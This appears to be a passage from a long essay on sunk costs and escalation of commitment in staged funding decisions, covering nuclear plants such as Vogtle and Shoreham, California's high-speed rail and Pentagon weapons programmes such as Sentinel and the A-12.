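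The difference between old and new CEOs fits Staw's idea that responsibility matters, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show how much it matters. The 7% effect that remains under a new CEO may be chance, or some newcomers may hesitate to write off the price they see in the accounts, as Thaler's explanation would allow. A company that relied on a change of CEO to remove the effect would be taking a risk.

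Shortage of money also seems to weaken the effect, probably because a company with little cash cannot keep covering the losses of a business it is reluctant to sell. A mental budget might do the same in an organisation that funds projects in increments.

The buyers in Guenzel's study, though, paid once and then decided whether to sell, so the study does not estimate the effect of splitting a payment into a series of requests. The venture capitalists in Guler's study did pay in rounds, but they chose which companies to fund again, and the study had nothing like an accidental price change to separate their biases from their judgement.

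The cost of the delayed sales is also uncertain, because detailed data on sale prices and cash flows are scarce. Guenzel estimated when each company would have sold the business if the price it paid had not risen, and found that companies performed poorly between that date and the actual sale. This happened mostly when the business was a substantial part of the company.

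## Infrastructure projects approved in stages

An American electric utility with a local monopoly can usually charge customers only for spending that a state commission allows. When a utility builds a power station, it must report its costs to the commission, whose staff may publish their own estimate of the remaining cost. Unlike most data from banks and venture capital firms, these records show what approvers knew when they decided to continue.

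Three nuclear projects make a useful comparison because they ended differently. The owner of Shoreham, on Long Island, finished its reactor and then gave it up. When Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, it was building four reactors of the same design, two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. The owners of Summer stopped construction, while the owners of Vogtle finished both reactors.

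### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989 after spending more than $5 billion, without ever running it commercially. Ross and Staw studied the company in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) because almost all earlier research on escalation had dealt with individuals.

In their account, the reasons for persisting changed over the years. At first nuclear power looked like a good investment. As costs rose, the managers who had backed the plant had their own judgement to defend, and later the company's survival and its relations with politicians also depended on the plant.

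By the end, the Shoreham reactor was ready, and the obstacle was Suffolk County's refusal to take part in evacuation planning, not the remaining cost. Nobody could be sure the plant would ever open. The company finally handed it to the state for $1 in a settlement that let the company raise its electricity rates. A careful estimate of the remaining cost might have stopped the project in its early years, but by the 1980s the company also needed a way to survive the loss.

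### Approving money already spent

Georgia Power owns 45.7% of Vogtle, and the state's Public Service Commission rules only on that share. The commission approved two new reactors in March 2009. Nobody had answered Georgia Power's call for competing offers, and the company's own study found nuclear power cheaper than gas or coal in most of the cases it tested, as the company later told the commission. The construction contract was close to fixed-price, which put most of the risk of overruns on the builders.

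The table shows Georgia Power's share of construction costs in billions of dollars, excluding interest and other financing costs. The figures come from the company, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023), and *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* by Newsome and Hayet (2019), two witnesses for the commission's staff. From 2017 they are net of $1.5 billion in compensation from Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, and the amounts already spent run to the end of the previous June.

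| Date | Already spent | Stated remaining cost | Forecast total | Decision or advice, and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | Little | 4.4 | 4.4 | Commission approves the reactors: favourable cost study, near-fixed price |
| December 2017 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.3 | Commission votes to continue: past spending, uncertain gas prices, public interest |
| November 2019 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 | Staff find it worth finishing: remaining cost below the benefit, barring a long delay |
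| December 2023 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 | Commission lets the company charge customers for 7.6: settlement with staff and other parties |

In mid-2017, after eight years, the remaining cost was $4.3 billion, almost the price of the whole job in 2009.

By 2023 Georgia Power had filed 28 half-yearly reports with the commission and answered more than 6,900 questions, so approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem was that the half-yearly votes concerned money the company had already spent. In August 2018, for example, the commission approved $448 million for the second half of 2017. It confirmed only that the company had spent the money, not that the spending was prudent, according to Georgia CEO's *Commission Verifies Expenses for Georgia Power's 18th Nuclear Plant Vogtle Construction Monitoring* (2018). Refusing a bill at that point could move the cost from customers to shareholders,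 but it could not prevent the spending.

Meanwhile, the commission put off a decision on the total cost. In its eighth report, the company asked to raise the project's official cost, then agreed with the commission's staff to shelve that request and any later ones. The agreement, quoted in Partnership for Southern Equity's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2017), excused staff from filing testimony on a higher cost until the first new reactor was complete. Similarly, a finance director might agree to keep paying invoices for billing software while leaving the official budget at $1 million, regardless of forecasts.

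This was less careless than it sounds, because the builders bore most of the overruns while the fixed-price contract lasted. One of the five commissioners said the builders had absorbed about $4 billion (Echols (2017), in *Echols Motion in Docket 29849*). The bankruptcy ended customers' protection, and the former regulator Bradford (2017) told the commission that they would now pay for most further underestimates.

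The company and the commission's staff also disagreed on the total cost. In November 2015, company witnesses estimated it at just over $7.4 billion including financing, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group. Later that month, the staff estimated it at $8.4 billion, 38% above the certified cost. The estimates differed partly because the staff included fuel savings that customers lost through the delays.

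### The vote of December 2017

After the bankruptcy, the commission told Georgia Power to say whether it wanted to continue and what that would cost (Middle Georgia CEO, *Commission Verifies Expenses for Georgia Power's 16th Nuclear Plant Vogtle Construction Monitoring*, 2017). The company asked to continue, with both reactors due 29 months later than the approved schedule. After hearings, the commission voted unanimously on 21 December to continue.

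The commission's staff had made the comparison that the standard rule requires, working out how high the company's costs could go before cancelling would be better for customers. The limit was about $9 billion for the whole project, including financing. The day before the vote, Sewell, Epps and colleagues (2017) passed the staff analysis to the commissioners in *Commissioner Advisory Staff Recommendations*. According to that analysis, finishing was "no longer economic" at the company's forecast. The commission still approved a forecast of $10.5 billion, which Echols told Utility Dive was $1.5 billion above break-even.

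Past spending was among Echols's reasons. In his motion, he refused to abandon "the nearly $5 billion we already have invested" on the strength of any gas price forecast. He had been blunter in an interview before the hearings, saying that telling customers he had spent $4.5 billion of their money and they had "nothing to show for it" would be a formula for getting unelected. Huntoon quotes the interview in *The Devil Went Down to Georgia*, an opinion column critical of the vote. The manager in Kanodia and colleagues' model keeps a bad project for much the same reason, except that he fears employers rather than voters.

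The staff's calculation already included the value of the half-built plant, because the work already done lowered the remaining cost. Giving weight to the $5 billion as well counts that value twice.

The argument about gas prices is stronger. Vogtle's main alternative was a gas-fired plant, so the reactors would look better if gas became expensive. Echols reasoned that cancelling might be an irreversible mistake, while the commission could continue and still cancel later. Huntoon objects that a forecast is in effect an average, so gas could turn out cheaper than forecast as well as more expensive, and cheaper gas would make the loss bigger.

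Huntoon also points out that the company's own consultant had estimated that suspending work for up to ten years would cost $112 million. By 2019, Georgia Power was spending more than that every month. If the aim was to keep the option of nuclear power open, a pause might have done so far more cheaply, but that depends on the cost of restarting, which is uncertain. Echols believed that if work had stopped after the bankruptcy, restarting it would have been far more expensive, if it was possible at all.

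The commission's chairman, Stan Wise, also cited fuel diversity and other non-economic benefits, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Georgia PSC approves Georgia Power's recommendation to move forward with Vogtle nuclear*. A regulator may reasonably pay for such benefits, but by the staff's figures they would have to be worth at least $1.5 billion to justify the vote. Echols gave no estimate of their value.

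On cost alone, the better evidence available in December 2017 was against continuing. The company's analysis supported finishing, but the staff's did not, and Echols himself credited the staff with foreseeing the delays and extra costs that the company had missed.

The commission also had an option between cancelling the project and accepting the company's forecast. Its staff proposed letting work continue but leaving the company to decide whether to spend anything above $9 billion at its own risk. In a brief that Sewell and colleagues quote, Georgia Power said that the owners would cancel on those terms and that the staff acknowledged this. In Lewis's model the sponsor can threaten to cancel, but here the requester made the threat, so the commission could insist on the staff's limit only if it was prepared to lose the reactors.

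The commissioners penalised delay by cutting the return the company could earn on the project. They had reason to, since the staff had calculated, in figures Huntoon quotes, that the delays so far would raise the company's lifetime profit on the project from about $7.4 billion to $12.6 billion. A requester that earns a return on whatever it spends has little reason to give early warning of higher costs. The staff complained that an accurate account from the company would have let the commission decide earlier, when sunk costs were less daunting.

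### Worth finishing two years later

The estimated total cost to all the owners rose again in 2018, passing $27 billion. *The Last Nuclear Power Plant Under Construction in the U.S* (Dobush, 2018) reports that the co-owners agreed to continue only after Georgia Power promised to pay more of any further overrun.

In November 2019, Newsome and Hayet estimated for the staff that finishing would leave customers $1.0 billion better off than cancelling and building a gas plant. Two years earlier, the staff had expected finishing to leave them $1.6 billion worse off. Changed assumptions may explain some of the difference, but Newsome and Hayet thought the result unsurprising so late in construction. The hospital's records system had also become worth finishing by the time of its fourth request.

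The expected gain of $1.0 billion was sensitive to gas prices, carbon charges and delays. The staff estimated a loss of $0.4 billion with low gas prices and no charge on carbon emissions, and a gain of $2.6 billion with high gas prices and a charge of $20 a ton. A further delay of about 18 months would eliminate the expected gain, and a delay of two years would turn it into a loss of $0.3 billion. The first reactor entered service about 20 months late and the second about 17 months late, so delay alone probably eliminated most or all of the gain.

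These estimates also left out $694 million that shareholders had agreed to pay. Leaving it out was reasonable for staff who represented customers, but the money still had to be spent. Including it would have cut the expected benefit from $1.0 billion to roughly $0.3 billion.

Past spending was legitimately relevant to the calculation only through its effect on tax. If Georgia Power cancelled the project, it could deduct its $5.9 billion of sunk costs from its taxable income over 3 years instead of 15. The staff valued the earlier deductions at $255 million and counted them in favour of cancelling, but the company left them out.

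Newsome and Hayet separately calculated costs over the plant's whole life, including the money already spent. After allowing for the timing of payments, Vogtle cost more than a gas plant in all nine combinations of gas and carbon prices. By July 2023, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Newsome was testifying that overruns and delays had "completely eliminated any benefit" over the plant's life. Fortune (2023) reports that Tricia Pridemore, who chaired the commission, still called the plant a success for Georgia and the country. Newsome's verdict is evidence against the decision to start in 2009, but it does not show that Georgia Power should have stopped in 2019.

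The company's construction costs ended about 40% above the 2017 forecast, but the 2023 settlement let it charge customers only 4% more than that forecast. The company had to cover the remaining $2.6 billion. Because the commission had postponed deciding who should pay, it kept some power over the company after it could no longer realistically stop the work. Even so, customers are paying for $7.6 billion of construction, although the staff had thought no more than $5.7 billion was worthwhile.

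### Why South Carolina stopped

South Carolina's Base Load Review Act of 2007 let a utility charge customers for the cost of financing a nuclear plant during construction. The utility could also recover prudent spending if it abandoned the plant. Regulators granted South Carolina Electric & Gas nine rate increases under the act. In July 2017, the company and its partner, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, stopped work on V.C. Summer after spending about $9 billion, citing the cost of finishing and years of further delay. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Vogtle was then the only new nuclear project under construction in the country.

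Vogtle's owners had spent a similar amount. Georgia Power had invested nearly $5 billion, which implies a total of about $11 billion if its partners had paid in proportion to their shares. The two projects also shared a reactor design and a bankrupt contractor, so the size of the sunk cost cannot explain why one stopped and the other continued.

Summer's owners made the decision to abandon it, whereas in Georgia the decision fell to elected commissioners, who would have had to explain the loss to voters. The South Carolina act also gave the owner some hope of recovering its money after stopping, which should make a write-off easier to accept. But Georgia Power was also asking to recover its money if it cancelled, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered.

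An unbiased regulator could have granted the nine rate increases in South Carolina on the information that South Carolina Electric & Gas chose to supply, so the increases do not show that the state's regulators were biased towards past spending either. The engineering firm Bechtel audited the Summer project in 2016, but Huntoon writes that the audit was never meant to become public. The chief executive of the utility's parent company later pleaded guilty to fraud over the project.

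### First budgets as down payments

Other requesters have been open about starting with a low figure. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column that a public project's first budget is only a down payment, and that nothing would be approved if people knew the full price at the start. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and highways, liked to start work before he had the money to finish. He expected legislators to pay for the rest because a half-built road would embarrass them. The nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quoted had the same idea.

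Starting construction before the designs are complete can also raise the remaining cost. Work at Vogtle began with incomplete designs, and workers often had to redo defective parts, according to a US Department of Energy report that Fortune describes.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. On average, rail projects cost 45% more, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The researchers argue that honest mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, and that forecasters would improve with experience. The researchers found no improvement over 70 years and concluded that promoters deliberately gave low figures to win approval, a practice Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

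The pattern can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose that ten possible railways would each cost $100 million, and that honest forecasters estimate half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million. If a government approves only those estimated below $100 million, every railway it builds will go 25% over budget. Eliasson and Fosgerau made this argument about selection in 2013. An average overrun therefore cannot by itself show whether forecasters lied or whether the government selected projects they had honestly underestimated.

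Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attribute much of the growth in costs to changes in scope, such as stations or tunnels that were not in the first plan. They also object to measuring overruns from an early budget, when the client may not have settled on a design. Overruns are usually much smaller when measured from the contract price.

The size of Vogtle's cost overrun depends heavily on the baseline. Georgia Power's final construction cost of $10.2 billion was 131% above the 2009 figure, 40% above the 2017 figure and 21% above the 2018 figure. The 2018 figure is the fairest baseline for judging the people who were managing the work by then. An approver who wants to know whether the first request was misleading needs the 2009 figure, because the commission used it to compare nuclear power with gas. A change of scope explains little of the overrun, since the company built the two reactors it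 had planned.

The cost of the first two reactors at Vogtle rose from a forecast of $660 million to more than $8 billion, according to Capitol Beat, which reports that Newsome saw many of the same problems the second time. The commission therefore had good reason to distrust the 2009 estimate and could have raised it, although it could not have worked out from that history how far to do so.

### Decisions made before the vote

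Cantarelli and colleagues (2010) define lock-in as the escalating commitment of decision-makers to an ineffective course of action. In a study of two Dutch railway lines, they distinguish the formal decision to build from the real one, which may come much earlier. Cost estimates tend to be lower at that earlier point, so an overrun measured from the formal decision understates how much costs have grown since the real one. Lock-in can also raise the actual costs, because decision-makers who have stopped looking for alternatives may accept an expensive design or route.

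The vote on Vogtle has some of these signs. Before the hearings, one commissioner said publicly that he wanted the project completed, the chairman called himself an unabashed supporter of nuclear power, and Echols published articles in favour of finishing the project. The hearings ended on 14 December, the parties had five days to file their arguments, and the commission voted two days after that deadline.

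Huntoon takes the speed as further evidence that the commissioners had already decided, but the commission had moved the vote up from February 2018 at Georgia Power's request, because a tax bill before Congress made the timing of a cancellation important (POWER, 2017). The earlier public statements are better evidence of lock-in. If the commissioners decided before the hearings, a more accurate estimate of the remaining cost would have come too late to change their decision.

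### Famous failures and an unfinished railway

Researchers did not choose these projects at random. Sleesman's 2012 meta-analysis notes that escalation occurred in many controversial or failed decisions, and cites Shoreham and Boston's Big Dig highway project as examples. McNamara and colleagues mention Shoreham's "billions of wasted dollars" alongside the Vietnam War.

Suppose 100 projects run into trouble, their owners continue with 80, and 60 of those turn out to be worth finishing. Someone who studies only the 20 failures will find that the owners persisted every time and may conclude that persistence is a mistake, even though it paid off in three out of four cases. The first two reactors at Vogtle would look like a classic case of escalation if judged by their budget, but Echols cited them as a decision that Georgians are now grateful for.

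A project still under way avoids some of this hindsight. In *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (Delaware Public Media, 2018), Sleesman used California's high-speed railway as an example of escalation. He said the state could not really stop because families and businesses had already moved and thousands of builders had started work. In July 2025 the federal government cancelled about $4 billion in grants for the line, complaining that California had spent some $15 billion without laying any high-speed track. The state pointed to the bridges and viaducts it had built, and its legislature promised another $1 billion a year until 2045. In December the state dropped its lawsuit over the grants and continued the project without them.

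Both governments based their arguments partly on what past spending had produced. The missing track does not show that spending another billion dollars on the line would be a mistake, and the viaducts support continuing only to the extent that they lower the remaining cost. California is building the section between Merced and Bakersfield first and may never find the money to reach Los Angeles or San Francisco. The state therefore needs to compare the remaining cost of that section with what it would be worth on its own.

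## Weapons programmes funded year by year

Congress votes on the American defence budget every year, so a weapon that takes 12 years to deliver comes up for money about a dozen times. Congress has done more than most approvers to protect itself against requests made in small steps. In the 1950s it decided that paying for weapons in yearly parts hid their cost, and it made a rule against the practice. In 1982 it added a law that requires the Pentagon to justify large programmes whose costs have grown too far.

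A large weapons programme needs approval from both the Pentagon and Congress. A senior Pentagon official decides at three milestones whether the programme may proceed. *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes Milestone A as approval to mature the technology, Milestone B as approval to begin full engineering development, and Milestone C as approval to start production. Congress provides the money separately, one year at a time.

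Suppose the Navy wants a $2 billion ship that will take five years to build. Under full funding, Congress must provide the whole $2 billion before the Navy can sign a construction contract. Under incremental funding, Congress might provide a first installment of $400 million, and the Navy could sign at once. Whether the Navy got the ship would then depend on this Congress and later ones providing the other four installments.

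### One aircraft carrier

Congress has allowed incremental funding for aircraft carriers since the 1990s. The table shows how much Congress provided for the *Gerald R. Ford*. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2025).

| Budget years | Purpose | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Parts that take a long time to make | 3,693.2 |
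| 2008–2012 | Construction, in five yearly parts | 8,157.4 |
| 2014–2021 | Cost growth | 1,465.9 |
| Total | | 13,316.5 |

Congress formally bought the ship in the 2008 budget, when the Navy estimated its total cost at $10.489 billion. Congress had already provided 35% of that sum, leaving a stated remaining cost of about $6.8 billion. The actual remaining cost was $9.6 billion. The ship's total cost therefore ended 27% above the estimate, but the remaining cost, which the standard rule uses, ended 42% above it.

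When the 2014 budget included the first money for cost growth, Congress had already provided 89% of the ship's final cost. Refusing the rest would have left the Navy with an unfinished carrier, so an unbiased approver would almost certainly have paid. Full funding based on the same low estimate would not have prevented these late requests.

The Navy still pays for carriers this way. Its 2027 budget request includes about $1.4 billion for the *Doris Miller*, on commitments that date from 2020, as Fabey reports in *Pentagon budget 2027*.

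### Why Congress wanted the whole price at the start

The Navy received its shipbuilding money in yearly instalments until an act of March 1951 ended the practice. In May 1957 George Mahon, who chaired the House subcommittee on defence spending, complained to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had signed other contracts with only part of the money in hand, apparently expecting later Congresses to supply the rest. Six days later the Pentagon issued a directive, already in preparation, that required officials to have enough money for complete, usable items before ordering them.

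The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*, a 2007 history of the rule, lists four objections to incremental funding: it makes the total cost hard to follow, lets the Pentagon start a weapon without stating or even knowing what it will cost, lets one Congress commit the next, and exposes half-built weapons to expensive interruptions. John Quetsch, a Pentagon budget official, acknowledged the second at a 1978 hearing. He said programme managers "want to get their foot in the door" and try to get Congress committed to the point where it has to bail them out.

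Supporters of increments can answer that a later Congress needs the power to stop "throwing good money after bad". Both sides therefore worry about escalation, but opponents of increments fear that a first payment will commit Congress to the rest, while supporters fear that a single large payment will remove its chances to stop. Under Adner and Levinthal's condition, those chances are worth having only if Congress uses them. A 2003 edition of White House budget guidance, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, lists cancelled investments and "the loss of sunk costs" among the bad results of paying in increments. Abandoning a half-built ship is a waste if finishing it would have been worth the remaining cost. But guidance that lists cancellation as a harm gives officials little encouragement to cancel anything.

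The rule has large gaps. It covers only the equipment budget, so Congress still funds research and development year by year, and a programme can spend many years in that stage. The Pentagon may also buy slow-to-make parts early, or buy parts in bulk for several years' production. Ballistic missiles, including the Minuteman, were exempt until the 1964 budget.

Some exceptions have made it almost impossible to keep a running total. For 1995, Congress approved $546.4 million from a special fund to buy two military cargo ships. The Pentagon used the money to help pay for parts of 16 ships, with contracts from the 1993 to 1997 budget years. It treated the fund as a common pool and spent the oldest money first, instead of reserving each year's money for particular ships. A few years later, the Air Force began requesting money for its C-17 transport planes only when payments to the contractor were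 due, which pushed $1.5 billion of requests into 2007 and 2008. The Air Force called this "transformation". The House Appropriations Committee said the proper term was incremental funding, and Congress added $585.9 million to pay for that year's 15 planes in full.

In 2001 some Navy officials proposed a third method, in which Congress would approve the whole price of a ship in one vote but spread the money over several budgets. Congress would then have had to act to stop a ship, whereas with ordinary increments it has to act each year to keep one going. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin's entrapment experiments suggest that the change would have made stopping rarer, since people spent more when their spending continued unless they chose to quit. Congress did not adopt the idea.

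### Low first estimates and contracts in many districts

Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, became known for attributing rising weapons costs to the way the Pentagon and Congress bargain. *Defense Power Games* (Spinney, 1990) blames bureaucratic gaming and vote-trading for costly weapons and shrinking forces. An introduction to the essay defines the two tactics most closely associated with his account. Front-loading means understating the full cost of a weapon to make it easier to start. Political engineering means placing contracts in so many congressional districts that a programme, once started, is hard to judge clearly, cut back or cancel. The tactics work best together, because the low estimate leaves time to spread the contracts before the real cost appears.

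Front-loading is the military version of what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation in civil projects, and it is as hard to prove. A 2017 RAND study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early. That could happen because contractors understated their costs or because engineers did not yet know how hard the work was.

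The cost estimate for the *Doris Miller* is similarly hard to interpret. It fell from $15.1 billion to $12.5 billion after the Navy arranged to buy the ship together with another carrier, and had risen back to $15.2 billion by the 2026 budget. The promised saving has gone, but these figures include inflation, which nobody could have forecast accurately in 2019.

Political engineering is a different kind of explanation because it doesn't require anyone who votes to make a mistake. Suppose a programme needs another $10 billion and will bring the country $6 billion of benefit, so an unbiased approver should stop it. If taxes and benefits fall equally on all 435 congressional districts, finishing costs each district $23 million and brings it $14 million. Now suppose the contractor spreads the work over 250 districts, at $40 million each. If each dollar of contracts is worth only 30 cents to a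 district, because many of the workers could find other jobs, the contracts bring each of these districts another $12 million of benefit. Each then gains $26 million at a cost of $23 million.

The members for the 250 districts where the contractor placed work are a majority of the House, and all of them have a reason to vote yes, even though the country as a whole loses $1 billion after counting the local gains. If the contractor had put all the work in 20 districts, the members for those districts would have supported the programme more strongly, but it would have lost the vote.

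None of these members gives any weight to past spending, so their λ is zero. Teaching them about sunk costs would not change their votes, and a newly elected member would vote the same way as their predecessor. Publishing a higher cost would help less than it should, because about half of any increase in a district's taxes would return to the district as local work.

The two explanations also differ in timing. The local gain depends on money still to come, so its influence fades as the work runs out, while a bias towards past spending grows as spending accumulates. A researcher could look for this difference by comparing members' votes on a programme before and after the contracts in their own districts end.

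The evidence that contractors deliberately spread work across states is mostly circumstantial. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 2,000 firms in 46 states supplied parts for aircraft carriers in 2019, which gives many members of Congress an interest in carriers. But a nuclear-powered ship needs so many different parts that the Navy would have hundreds of suppliers even if no one had thought about votes. Voters' jobs can influence Congress whether or not anyone planned the spread.

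### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to compare a programme's cost per unit with an official estimate called the baseline. A rise of 15% above the current baseline, or 30% above the original one, is a significant breach, which the Pentagon must report to Congress. A rise of 25% above the current baseline, or 50% above the original one, is a critical breach. The Pentagon must then either end the programme or certify within 60 days that it is essential to national security, and explain why the cost rose. The 60 days run from the date a formal cost report is due, so the whole process can take much longer.

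In 2009 Congress strengthened the law by presuming that a programme in critical breach will end unless the defence secretary certifies it. The secretary must also find that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new estimate is reasonable, that managers can control further growth, and that the programme matters more than those that will lose funding to pay for it. A certified programme loses its latest milestone approval and must obtain it again.

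The laboratory evidence on active choices and opportunity costs supports these remedies. However, while the presumption requires the Pentagon to give its reasons, it leaves the decision with the secretary, who runs the department that wants the weapon. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a 2025 campaign document, objects that the secretary can reinstate a programme regardless of its overruns, delays or failures.

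The hospital's records system shows how much depends on the review after a breach. The team's cumulative cost rises from 80 to 115 at the second request, a 44% increase that would be a critical breach. If the hospital adopts 115 as its new baseline, the rise to 150 at the third request is 30%, another critical breach. Stopping is still the right decision at both points, but a reviewer who accepted the team's stated remaining costs of 75 and 70 would let the project continue each time. The Pentagon has an office that makes independent cost estimates, so its reviewers at least don't have to rely on the requester's figures alone.

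A breach also doesn't always mean that the first estimate was too low, because cost per unit can rise when the order shrinks. Suppose the Air Force plans to spend $5 billion developing an aircraft and another $5 billion buying 100 of them, which comes to $100 million each including development. If it cuts the order to 60, the total falls to $8 billion but the cost of each aircraft rises to $133 million, which is a critical breach. The Congressional Research Service reports that smaller orders directly caused some breaches.

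Programmes breached the limits 24 times in the ten years from 2012, and 12 of those breaches were critical. The average was 2.4 breaches a year, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. This fall is the best evidence in the law's favour, because it may mean that the 2009 reforms produced more honest baselines. It may also mean that managers learned to stay below the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) reports analysts' complaints that managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach, and that Congress learns of breaches too late to do much about them.

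The Pentagon has ended a few programmes after critical breaches. It dropped a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, before the presumption existed. It dropped a family of radios for Army vehicles in 2011, after the presumption was introduced. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report counts breaches but not terminations, so it does not show what share of programmes in breach were ended. That share alone would not be strong evidence for or against escalation, since many programmes in breach are worth finishing at their remaining cost.

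### Sentinel

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile that the Air Force is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which is more than 50 years old. The programme also has to replace over 600 facilities, including silos and command centres, in five states. The costs and decisions below come mainly from Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

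| Date | Estimated total cost | Decision or position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $77.7 billion | Pentagon grants Milestone B, with the missile due in service in 2029 |
| January 2024 | About $160 billion | Pentagon declares a critical breach |
| July 2024 | $140.9 billion if restructured | Pentagon certifies the programme and revokes Milestone B |
| September 2026 | New estimate not ready | Service date now the early 2030s, and a new Milestone B due by the end of the year |

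The Pentagon continued the programme because it considered the missile too important to national security to cancel. Past spending was not part of that reason and probably had little influence on it. The programme had been in full development for less than four years, the missile had never flown, and nearly all the construction remained to be done. Even if an approver had counted every dollar already spent as a dollar of benefit, the total would have been small compared with the remaining cost of well over $100 billion.

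A bigger problem with the decision is that nobody put a price on the benefit. If the country must have a new land-based missile, no remaining cost is too high, and the standard rule can never give a reason to stop. It is then more useful to compare the missile with other ways of doing the same job. The certification meant that the Pentagon had found no acceptable cheaper alternative. But the delays may keep the Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO report described in Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). This suggests that there were options in 2024 between replacing the missile at once and having none. The old missile is still not a permanent substitute, because parts for test flights are already a concern.

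Sentinel's silos and command centres bring a great deal of work to a few Great Plains states, whose members of Congress have an obvious interest in it. This is weak evidence of political engineering, though, because the Air Force put its silos there in the 1960s. While the new generation of nuclear weapons was still in early development, the watchdog group POGO called the $1 trillion estimate for all of them deliberately low, and predicted that contracts in hundreds of districts would make the spending unstoppable. Sentinel's cost has since nearly doubled. This is consistent with POGO's accusation, but anyone who knew the history of weapons estimates would have expected it even without suspecting deceit.

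The Pentagon decided to continue before it knew what the restructured Sentinel missile would cost. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reports that in April 2026 the general in charge told senators an official estimate would be complete by the summer. The figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Work continued in the meantime, and the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) presents progress on the missile and its command systems during the restructuring as grounds for confidence in the coming decision.

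Some of that progress is real evidence. In February GAO had projected the first flight for March 2028, about four years late, but by September the Air Force expected to begin flight tests in 2027, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. Software is a weaker point, and GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not settled its design or delivery schedule.

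The new Milestone B will probably also bring a new baseline. If that baseline is $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach will not occur until the cost reaches about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate. As at Vogtle, the later baseline is fairer to the current managers but hides how wrong the first estimate was.

### The A-12

Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, faced a similar decision in January 1991 and chose to end the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy's carriers. Their 1988 contract limited the price to about $4.8 billion. In April 1990, after reviewing the Pentagon's main aircraft programmes, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on course. In June the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the limit by more than they could absorb. Cheney refused to rescue them,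 and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January, after it had paid about $2.7 billion and before any A-12 had flown.

Cheney said that nobody could tell him what the aircraft would cost, even to develop, or when it would be ready, and that figures he had received a few months earlier were wrong. He used past results nearly as the standard rule requires. The overrun had shown that the requester's estimates were unreliable, so he had no reliable estimate of the remaining cost to compare with the benefit. He cancelled the aircraft despite having supported it earlier, although the responsibility effect predicts that this support should have made him more reluctant. He could say that he had been misled, which makes it easier to reverse a decision without admitting poor judgement.

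The Pentagon did not have a reliable remaining cost for Sentinel in 2024 either, so cost uncertainty alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The Navy had better alternatives in 1991, when it could keep flying its existing attack aircraft and buy an enlarged version of its F/A-18 fighter. The Cold War was also ending.

The contract also mattered because it capped the A-12's price. Cheney could continue only by agreeing to pay more, and if he did nothing the contractors would bear the loss. The government could also demand some of its money back by declaring them in default. It asked for about $1.35 billion and, after 23 years in court, settled for aircraft and ship work worth about $400 million. Like the owners of the Summer reactors, Cheney had some prospect of recovering money by stopping, though that prospect proved to be worth far less than it must have seemed in 1991.

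Cheney acted 18 years before Congress introduced the presumption of termination. He did not need it, because he distrusted the estimates and had an acceptable alternative. In 2024 an approver who saw no alternative continued the programme despite the presumption.

### Buying fewer, or paying sooner

The full-funding rule has had clearer effects on purchases that have not yet begun. In 2006 the Navy asked for $2.57 billion as the first instalment on two destroyers. The House Appropriations Committee would not accept a change of policy to paying in instalments, so it approved the same sum to buy one destroyer outright, which would have halved the order. The final House-Senate agreement allowed both ships as a one-time exception, with a stated total of $6.58 billion.

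In the same budget, the Pentagon asked to pay for F-22 fighters in increments. The House committee could either agree or find $1.4 billion in savings elsewhere to pay for 20 aircraft in full, and it found the savings. The full-funding rule made Congress pay sooner and take money from other programmes, but it did not stop the Air Force from getting the fighters.

A corrected estimate had more effect that year on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters. The Navy revealed that its earlier estimate of the cost per ship had left out items such as contract changes and planning. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended buying one ship instead of the two requested, and taking back money for a ship the Navy could no longer afford to order. Because the Navy had not started these ships, it had little to write off, and the committee could refuse them without leaving anything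 half built.

Full funding can even protect a weapon once it is under way. Quetsch told Congress in 1978 that the Pentagon had sometimes cancelled or reduced some programmes so that it could complete others within its budget. This limits the Pentagon's overall spending, but not necessarily that of the programme that overran. A cheaper and better-run programme may lose its money because the overrunning one is closer to completion.

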